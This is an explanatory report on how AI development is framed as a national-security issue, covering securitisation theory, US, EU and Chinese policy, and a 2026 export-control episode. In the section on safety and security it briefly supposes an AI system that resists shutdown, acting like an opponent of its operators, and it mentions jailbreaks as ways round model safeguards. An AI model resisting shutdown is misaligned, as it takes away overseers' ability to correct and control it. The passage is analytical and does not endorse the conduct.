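# Securitisation of AI development and its effect on developers' safety decisions

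## What securitisation means and which safety decisions it can affect

An issue is securitised when an audience comes to accept it as a threat to survival, so that governments handle it by exceptional means instead of ordinary politics. Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer that evening, and objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

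A company normally decides who may use its commercial products, within the law. Here a government intervened, citing national security. Researchers in international relations have studied such shifts since the late 1980s, mostly in fields like migration, public health and the environment. They distinguish between the claim that something is a threat, other people's acceptance of that claim, and the measures that follow.

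### Claims, audiences and exceptional measures

Securitisation theory came from a group known as the Copenhagen School, and most later writers start from the version in *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. It has five parts. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority, declares that something valued (the referent object, classically a nation) faces a danger it may not survive (the existential threat). The actor asks for exceptional measures, meaning steps that the usual rules would forbid or slow down. An audience then accepts or refuses.

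*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses the same five parts to study how American officials, experts and news media talk about AI. Here the actor may be a government commission or a group of scientists. The referent object may be the United States or, in what theorists call macrosecuritisation, humanity as a whole. The measures discussed go as far as a Manhattan Project-style programme, which a commission advising Congress recommended in 2024 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of task).

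According to the 1998 book, as quoted in the review *‘Securitization’ revisited*, an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Until then, there is only a securitising move. In the earlier *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs the act it names, as "I promise" does. When a state's representative calls a development a security problem, that person claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. On this account, a declaration by elites is enough to securitise an issue.

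The two accounts have never fully merged, and the difference matters for AI. If a declaration is enough, a president securitises AI by giving a speech, but if an audience must agree, one has to establish who agreed and how anyone could tell. The theory is not well developed on this point. Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq, recounted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, does show that there can be several audiences. Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but got the formal consent of Parliament, which was what he needed. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by letter, without a vote in Congress, so the audience whose agreement mattered was probably a small one within the government. Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia, proposed a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a claim. This test is usable, but policies change by degrees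 and nobody has settled how much change is enough.

### Why a successful claim need not be a true one

Audiences can accept false claims. George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Audiences can also fail to recognise a real danger. *'Securitization' revisited* summarises Curley and Herington's comparison of avian flu in Vietnam and Indonesia. The Vietnamese government succeeded in making the disease a security matter, mainly because a centralised state could spread its message to the public with little resistance. In Indonesia, elites in Jakarta attempted the same, but a decentralised administration kept frustrating their efforts.

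Wæver also warns that people in power can use the word "security" to gain control of an issue. The communist governments of Eastern Europe did this by tying "order" to the survival of their own system, which gave them a pretext for acting against anyone who pressed for change.

Security claims about AI may still be true, but a government's decision to treat a model as a threat is not by itself evidence that the model is dangerous. That evidence has to come from testing the model. The June dispute was about this kind of evidence, with Anthropic arguing that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws.

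### Securitisation by routine

Bigo and other researchers, whom some call the Paris School, think that the Copenhagen account pays too much attention to speeches. Bigo studied the police officers, border guards and intelligence officers who deal with migration in Europe. He argues that their everyday work, such as profiling populations and assessing risks, helped turn migration into a security matter and put asylum on a continuum with terrorism and drug trafficking. Basaran similarly argues that states use quite ordinary legislation to set up waiting zones inside airports, although these zones look like exceptional measures. *‘Securitization’ revisited* concludes that, if she is right, the presence of exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitisation has happened.

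The same could happen with AI. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, its letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The emergency lasted less than three weeks, but such an arrangement could give officials a part in a developer's decisions for years without another announcement.

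The wider definition can count too much as securitisation. Most scholars of European migration policy hold that governments securitised migration. Boswell disagreed, because she found very few attempts in public debate to link migration with terrorism, and Neal traced the EU's border agency, Frontex, to a "risk approach" instead of a successful securitising move. They all studied much the same record, but their conclusions depended on whether they gave more weight to speech or to practice. If the practice test were applied loosely to AI, every official who inspects a model would count as a securitising actor. A claim that routine practices have securitised AI should rest on further evidence, for instance that security agencies gained a say they did not have before.

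### Threat logic and risk logic

Some appeals to security name no enemy. Corry, writing about climate change, separated claims about an existential threat with a direct cause from claims about conditions that make some future harm possible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells carry the distinction over to AI and set ordinary politics beside it:

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
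| What speakers describe | Direct harm, usually from an adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm, often with nobody to blame | A problem that policy can measure and adjust |
| What they ask for | Urgent defence | Better governance and more resilience | A balance with other goods |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and action free of the usual limits | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |

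They find both logics in official American documents. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, 10.67 per cent of the tags they assigned to the text concerned militarisation and 3.34 per cent concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. These counts measure vocabulary, and a national security commission will discuss armed forces whatever it thinks of AI, so the differences probably reflect the two institutions more than any change in American policy.

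The line between risk logic and ordinary politics is also loose. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place the language of the 2023 order under risk logic. Yet one of its main demands is that developers report on the training and testing of models above a set threshold, and they regard this as the kind of rule that drug makers and the aviation industry already follow. They think government registration and control of every system above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first. The practical difference for a developer is large, because it can plan around a standing test requirement but not around an urgent order that gives no details of the danger, which is how Anthropic described the letter it received.

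### Safety and security

People who work on AI also use "safety" and "security" for different dangers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, especially through faults and accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot giving out false information. "Security" means protecting the system from people who attack or exploit it, for example by poisoning its training data.

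Accidents and attacks call for different kinds of reasoning. An engineer working to prevent accidents can estimate how often a fault occurs and try to reduce the average harm. Averages mislead when there is an attacker, because a failure that would happen by chance once in a million uses is one the attacker can cause every time. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case, and a single successful attack can discredit a defence.

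Institutions have often kept safety and security apart. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a separate programme on adversarial attacks. Such divisions leave gaps, as when the US medical device regulator, which already had a framework for managing safety risks, had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both ideas. When negotiators propose an agreement on "AI safety", the other side may understand something wider or narrower than they meant.

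In practice, safety and security problems overlap. A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, is a security failure that becomes a safety matter if the model then helps someone do harm. Technical security concerns a system and national security concerns a state, but the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can be a problem for both.

Wæver gives a reason to expect securitisation to affect responses to the two dangers differently. He argued that security has always concerned a contest of wills, in which one actor tries to override another, and he doubted that environmental damage belonged there because it is generally unintentional. By the same reasoning, threat logic suits spies, thieves and hostile armies much better than it suits a badly specified training objective, where nobody intends the harm. A government that thinks about AI in terms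 of threats may therefore press developers hard to protect their models from theft and take less interest in accidents. Loss of control over an advanced system is harder to classify, because Qi and colleagues list it under safety, yet a system that resisted shutdown would act much like an opponent of its operators.

### Safety decisions, and how to judge an effect on them

A safety decision, as the term applies to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), is any choice that affects the risk from their models, whether the danger comes from a fault or from an adversary. The main ones are:

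- whether to pause the training or deployment of a model until adequate safeguards exist;
- how thoroughly to test it, and who does the testing. Anthropic says that its own staff, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards on Fable 5, one of the two models it later withdrew;
- which safeguards to build in. Classifiers, small AI systems that block dangerous requests, are one example, and they carry a cost: ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reported that a tighter version might also stop more harmless requests;
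- which uses to permit, including military ones;
- when to release a model and to whom. OpenAI put off the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as The Straits Times reported;
- what to disclose about capabilities, weaknesses and misuse, and whether to tell the public or only the government.

It is hard to show that security framing changed one of these decisions, because the same companies also compete for customers, staff and investment. It helps to ask whether the decision changed, whether the people who made it gave security as the reason, and whether commercial competition alone would explain it.

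Identifying a change requires a baseline, such as an earlier policy, a published commitment, or what similar companies were doing at the time. If an executive warns of losing to China but the company tests its next model for as long as its last one, the warning is a securitising move with no visible effect on testing. Such cases are easy to overlook. *‘Securitization’ revisited* observes that the wider literature has mostly studied securitisation that succeeded, and collecting only the dramatic episodes in AI would repeat that bias.

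Stated reasons are evidence of motive, but weak evidence when the speaker stands to gain. Wæver's point about people in power applies equally to a company that asks for looser rules in the name of national strength. The absence of a stated security reason also proves little, because if Bigo is right, officials and firms can treat a matter as a security issue without saying so. A government and a company may also give different reasons for the same outcome.

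Commercial competition is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because, like rivalry between states, it often pushes developers to move faster. A company that cuts its testing short to launch before a domestic competitor, and mentions China in the announcement, might well have cut it short anyway. Decisions that cost the developer money are better evidence of the security argument's effect, as are comparisons with developers who are under the same commercial pressure but face no such argument. If those developers make the same decision, the argument probably had little effect.

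In June 2026, Anthropic reversed a release within hours. The government cited national security, Anthropic said it had to obey the law, and it is hard to see a competitive motive for taking its newest product away from every customer. The case is therefore good evidence, and clearer than most, that security powers changed a developer's decision. It does not show that the change made anyone safer. Anthropic thought it did not, because it considered the flaws the model had found minor and already known.

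## How AI development comes to be presented as a matter of national security

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Executives, independent experts and government commissions have since told American officials that the country's power or survival depends on staying ahead. The Biden and second Trump administrations both acted on that claim, but with different policies.

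### One securitising move, element by element

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay has every element of a securitising move, and he states most of them openly.

The threat is that China might be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the main steps of the argument. Aschenbrenner finds it "strikingly plausible" that AGI will arrive by 2027. Such systems could take over AI research and speed it up so much that a country a few months ahead might have vastly better AI than a rival whose systems are still roughly human-level. The leading country could then use its AI to gain superhuman hacking abilities, billions of drones, and missile defences that would make the rival's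 nuclear deterrent useless.

All of this is a forecast, including the threat from China. Aschenbrenner describes what China could do "if and when" the Communist Party mobilises for the race, so he was asking readers to accept a threat from an effort that, by his own account, had not yet properly started.

The referent object is less clear. Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival" will be at stake, and the free world is larger than any one state, so his essay strictly fits the definition of macrosecuritisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless class it as national securitisation, because the United States stands in for the free world and the danger comes from a rival country. That seems right, since he proposes measures for the United States to take. He calls for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply, and would offer China a deal, including shared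 safety norms, once the United States was clearly going to win. By his reasoning, a pause before then would endanger what he wants to protect.

Aschenbrenner held no public office, and his authority came from having worked inside a frontier developer. His essay's most important audience was American officials, because only their government could carry out most of what he proposed. He also had money at stake. Soon after publishing the essay, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. This is a reason to look for independent confirmation of his forecasts, though it does not make them wrong.

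### Companies as securitising actors

Frontier developers and defence technology firms had made similar claims for years. *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed US-China race. One co-author, Yi-Ling Lu, drew on the paper for the Transformer article.

In the earliest case she gives, from 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official came to regard the claim as a sales pitch. This attempt at securitisation had a speaker, a threat and a request, but it failed because it did not persuade its audience.

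Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the Pentagon, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the merging of economic and security goals as a critical asset for American AI firms, because it brings them government patronage. Companies have also cited competition with China to argue against regulation.

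Most of these speakers clearly had a financial motive, but it is harder to show that their claims caused the policies that followed. Lu herself identifies other influences, including researchers concerned about catastrophic risk who moved from think tanks into the Biden White House. She discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks she names.

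The companies also disagree about policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and holds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's own interests, since Nvidia earns money from chip exports and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Both accept that there is a contest to win, but a government that agrees with them on this still has to choose between opposite policies.

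### What shows that the claim was accepted

Jackson proposed that a change in policy is the sign of acceptance. By that measure, the first large sign came in October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. A year earlier the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of the commission's target.

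In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The commission was the securitising actor, with an official standing that Aschenbrenner lacked, and Congress was its audience. The threat was that a rival would acquire AGI first, and the referent object was the United States. The commission conveyed how exceptional the measure would be mostly by comparing it to the original Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under military direction.

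This recommendation gave the claim the authority of an advisory body, but Congress still had to agree, so it does not prove that the government had accepted the claim. Four months later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2025) looked for signs of a state AI programme and found very few. The Pentagon had not hired major researchers or built up large stocks of AI chips, and its AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits.

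In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compared this approach to the space race, a contest with one finish line and one victor. But several of Trump's advisers did not see AGI as the finish line. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

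That definition is close to ordinary trade policy. By October 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025), the consensus that had put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals was breaking down, as the administration turned to exporting American chips and models. Two successive governments accepted that AI is a contest with China, but neither adopted the crash programme that the commission had based on that premise.

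### What American institutions write about AI

Prominent cases like these can give a false impression of how American institutions usually discuss AI. To get a wider view, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 speech acts (documents and public statements) from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

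"Security" was the most common tag, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "militarisation" with 575, "regulation" with 457, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times, but alongside "threat" only 7 times and "adversary" once. "Militarisation" appeared alongside "adversary" 18 times. American writers seem to discuss AI regulation and foreign adversaries in largely separate passages.

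US government institutions differ in how they frame AI as a security matter. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the study treats as a clear case of threat logic, refers to China 696 times. In a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, 43.7 per cent of the tags concerned militarisation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "risk" alone accounted for 42.24 per cent of the tags. A 2024 State Department statement had no security framing.

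Most of the scientific groups took humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected, though Aschenbrenner was an exception among the experts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, called for international governance and used risk logic. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, is closer to threat logic.

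Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the party in power explains the difference, because most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government reads much more like a risk-based document.

The study cannot show how common security framing is. The researchers chose government documents because they explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so they were bound to find such language. With only 25 texts, one long commission report can also change the totals considerably. The division between institutions is more believable because it is based on differences between the documents and depends less on the totals.

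### What the US, the EU and China each treat AI as

The word "safety" can refer to a different problem in other countries. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They built a network for each government by linking terms that appeared together in a moving 15-word window, then took three measurements.

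Degree centrality measures how many other terms a term connects to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to connections with well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang use it to find the mechanisms through which officials govern. Normalised pointwise mutual information measures how strongly two terms are associated. For terms x and y it is log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −log p(x,y), where p is the share of windows that contain the term or the pair. It is 0 if the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only ever appear together.

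| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is treated as | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Infrastructure to keep stable |
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

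On Guo and Zhang's reading, a European official who asks whether an AI system is safe wants to know if it meets health and rights standards and has the paperwork to prove it. An American official wants to know how likely it is to fail in a given sector, such as education or finance. A Chinese official wants to know how the service will affect social order. They conclude that the three governments are governing different things under the same name, and that agreeing on principles will not lead them to agree in practice.

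Their numbers support the European part of this best. A single use of a word falls into 15 successive windows, so "health", which appears in 975 windows in the European texts, was used at least 65 times. "Stability" appears in 135 windows in the Chinese texts, which means about nine uses. In the American texts, "robustness" and the next closest term, "reliability", appear in 15 windows each, so the finding that Americans understand safety as technical performance seems to rest on one use of each word.

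The American texts also include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Guo and Zhang warn that policy documents record how officials intend to govern, and that enforcement may differ.

They assume that all three governments have securitised AI, but much of what they describe looks like ordinary administration. The EU also requires medical devices to be certified before they go on sale. They also argue that if governments regulate different objects, they cannot be competing for a single asset. This does not follow, because two countries can write very different rules for chatbots and still want the same chips and engineers.

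### Security and AI inside China

Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), an early study of the Chinese case, argues that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its plans, and that worries about the regime's survival made this easier. Chinese officials, like American ones, could use the language of security to get other people to act.

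The Chinese authorities closely regulate what their developers' models produce. The terms that Guo and Zhang found near *anquan* include testing, grading and filing (registering a service with the authorities), and the rules make companies that offer AI services responsible for labelling generated content. The state seems to have kept more distance from development itself. Leicht observed in early 2025 that the Communist Party was about as involved with AI labs as with car makers, and far less involved than with its main military contractors.

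Ó hÉigeartaigh draws a stronger conclusion from this distance. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted the story of a race to AGI almost entirely by themselves. His later article is headlined *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is trying to reach AGI first.

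Chinese policy documents mostly support his view. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would probably need. This is the strongest evidence, because leaders can choose their words for foreign readers but would struggle to hide the diversion of a whole industry's chips.

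There is evidence on the other side too. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have voiced similar ambitions. Amadori and colleagues also note that the state-controlled Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan for AI, and that the authorities have told leading figures in Chinese AI to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice suggests that the government sees AI as more than just another industry.

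American export controls may partly explain China's restraint. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so spreading existing AI through factories and services may be their best strategy whatever their leaders want. If so, the restraint could end when the chip shortage does. Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work also gave China a larger role. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned against the rhetoric of a race but wrote that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced goal of global leadership.

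The claim that the race story is mainly Western holds up fairly well if it refers to a government-led race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who worry a great deal about such a race, agree that China does not yet appear determined to pursue one. The claim is much weaker if it refers to securitisation in general, because Chinese authorities had their own reasons to treat AI as a security matter.

### Whether securitisation would have come anyway

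Many people who describe AI as a national-security issue predict that governments will take control of advanced AI and say that everyone should prepare. Leicht thinks such predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Companies, safety advocates and policy organisations hear that securitisation is coming and rewrite their proposals to fit. Money and attention follow, and the government then has a security policy ready to adopt, although nobody has debated whether it is a good idea.

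Leicht points out that several groups gain from presenting AI as a matter of national security. Large developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence firms could win contracts. Safety advocates may hope that a Republican administration that dislikes regulating commercial products will accept rules for a strategic technology. A week before Leicht wrote, the *Superintelligence Strategy* had proposed deterrence between AI powers. Its authors included a safety advocate and the head of a defence contractor.

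He gives several reasons why a government takeover of AI development is not inevitable. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb, which no company would have built. A takeover would also be expensive, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the state to stay out. Computers and the internet also had great strategic value, yet private companies still provide most of both.

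The opposing view is that AI's military usefulness will make it a national security issue regardless of how anyone presents it. Allen and Chan predicted in 2017 that AI would change national security so deeply that governments would consider extraordinary measures, as they did in the first decades of nuclear weapons. Two years later, Leung expected developers to face growing restrictions such as export controls. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite both forecasts, and events have since supported both. Leicht concedes that a large enough gain in capability would make some government intervention nearly unavoidable, and that an outside shock could remove the obstacles.

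The order of events gives some support both to the view that persuasion made AI a security matter and to the view that its military usefulness did. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI's military value was still mostly unproven. Officials were acting on forecasts, and persuasive speakers have the most influence in those conditions. China faced the same technology and had similar military reasons to want it, but its authorities intervened less in development. If usefulness alone determined policy, the two governments should have behaved more alike.

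The controls on Anthropic in June 2026 fit the other explanation better. Several advisers in the administration that imposed them had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and the dispute was about software flaws that an existing model could find. Officials could see a security problem there without forecasting superintelligence. Even so, the Commerce Department used export controls and a ban on access by foreign nationals, which are tools for keeping technology from rivals. Those tools would be familiar to officials who had spent years thinking about AI as a contest with China, whereas a regulator worried about software flaws might have asked for more testing first.

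Some government involvement was likely once models had abilities that armed forces and intelligence agencies care about. The security framing probably had more effect on how soon governments acted and what they tried to control than on whether they got involved. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that American talk of a race will also persuade China to join one, though the evidence for that is still thin. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

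## Why governments put state interests ahead of domestic AI policy

A government that sees AI as a contest with a rival state also has domestic aims for it, such as protecting jobs and consumers. Realist scholars of international relations argue that those aims give way when they conflict with the state's security. Their critics answer that domestic groups largely decide what a government counts as security. American AI policy since 2025 supports the critics more than the speeches about China would suggest.

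### The realist argument

Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states. A company wronged by a rival can go to court, but a state under attack may get no help, and it can never be sure what its neighbours intend. It therefore has to provide for its own security. Since a state that does not survive cannot pursue any other aim, realists conclude that survival must come first whenever it conflicts with prosperity or individual rights.

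Statesmen reasoned this way long before scholars built a theory on it. Giovanni Botero's *The Reason of State* (1589) explained how rulers found, keep and enlarge a dominion, and its title came to mean that rulers may break ordinary rules to preserve the state. Cardinal Richelieu, France's chief minister in the 1620s and 1630s, broke the military power of Protestants at home while paying Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs abroad. The nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke turned the maxim into a causal claim, that the struggle for independence forces a state to arrange its internal affairs for self-preservation. Historians call this view the primacy of foreign policy.

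Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his account, states that neglect their security suffer for it, and the others imitate whatever works. Governments therefore tend to behave alike, largely regardless of whether their leaders are ruthless or their countries are democracies. On this view, if AI gives one great power a military advantage, its rivals have to match it or live with the danger, whatever their voters think of the technology.

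The argument is weakest where it moves from survival to particular policies, because few policies decide whether a state survives. A testing rule that delayed each new American model by a month might slightly reduce the country's power relative to China, and Waltz's theory gives no way to judge how much safety is worth that loss. He meant it to explain broad patterns and denied that it could predict a given state's foreign policy. Survival is at stake only under a forecast like Aschenbrenner's, in which the first country to build superintelligence can disarm the others. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and point out that it assumes a state could control such a system. If it could not, winning the race would not make the state secure.

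### Domestic explanations

Around 1930 the German historian Eckart Kehr reversed Ranke's claim, arguing that Germany began building a great battle fleet in 1898 mainly because of a domestic bargain. Industrialists wanted the orders, landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, and each group supported the other's demand. Both also hoped that a popular navy would draw workers away from the socialists. On this reading, foreign danger was mostly the government's justification for the ships.

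Andrew Moravcsik argues in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) that a government pursues the preferences of whichever groups in society it represents, so explaining its policy starts with finding out whose preferences won. On this view, a company can help to define the national interest and so has no need to overrule it. Nvidia and Anthropic were both attempting this when they gave officials opposite advice on chip exports, each arguing that its advice would keep America strong.

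In his 1988 article on two-level games, Robert Putnam describes national leaders as bargaining with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, parties and industries at another. He calls the range of agreements that could win approval at home a "win-set", and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing more, but one that is too narrow rules out any deal.

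These theories lead to different expectations. If rivalry with China drives policy, American decisions should change mainly when China's capabilities or conduct change. If domestic politics drives it, decisions should change with elections, lobbying and scandals, even when little has changed abroad.

### How the law makes room for the priority

The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. Systems that also have civilian uses fall under the Act. The exemption partly reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states, but it still puts weapons and much intelligence work outside Europe's main AI law.

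The United States prioritises state interests mostly through powers given to the president and his departments. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which technologies need an export licence, and Congress exempted those decisions from the usual rules on public comment and from most court review. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. Biden's 2023 order relied on that Act to impose reporting duties on developers.

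Congress added controls on American investment in Chinese AI and chips to that act in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue the detailed rules, according to Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime*. Congress imposed these controls for security reasons, but they exempt the security agencies' "authorized intelligence activities", according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

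Judges usually accept the government's view of what security requires. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described courts' traditional reluctance to intrude on military and national-security decisions. In January 2025, the Court gave considerable weight to the government's assessment of the danger from China when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. But judges do not always defer. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep up production during the Korean War, and in 2026 judges had to decide what actions the Pentagon could take against Anthropic.

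These powers allow a president to put security first, but don't oblige him to. He decides what security requires with little outside check, so a lobbyist who persuades the White House gains a great deal.

### What Biden's officials said in private

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) draws on an interview with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, three days before he left office, and on private conversations with other senior officials. It reports that those officials worried about jobs, ethics and misinformation, but "basically said" that nothing mattered except keeping China from winning, and calculated every move and risk with that aim.

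Those words are the journalists' paraphrase of unnamed people, and the administration's record was more mixed. It had imposed some rules on developers at home, and the investor Marc Andreessen feared that its officials would strangle AI start-ups. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stated that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026) recalls that statement in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* and argues that neither country can safely race ahead without discussing the dangers with the other. The Axios account fits export controls best, since the administration was still adding to them in its last days.

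### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri defines the "Regulation Sacrifice" as the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. Governments that believe this put off strict domestic rules until they have a lead nobody can close.

Much of Abiri's evidence comes from March 2025, when companies responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", said that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for national law to displace state rules affecting frontier models, which is known as federal pre-emption. Anthropic's submission supports his argument less clearly.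 Abiri quotes its call to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which is a form of oversight.

The submissions show which reasons companies expected to persuade officials, but a firm that wanted to avoid the cost of complying with fifty states' rules would ask for pre-emption even if China had no AI industry. Politicians used similar language. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and warned against European-style rules. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, called for guardrails but also warned that China could leap ahead.

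Abiri then argues that the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if a short burst of speed produced a lasting lead, regulation slowed developers appreciably, and being first brought more security than rushing put at risk.

Abiri argues that a lead would not last, citing Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on the site fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity. But users' preferences are weak evidence of how well a model can hack or design weapons, and the figures end in early 2025. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, as believers in the dominance doctrine expect.

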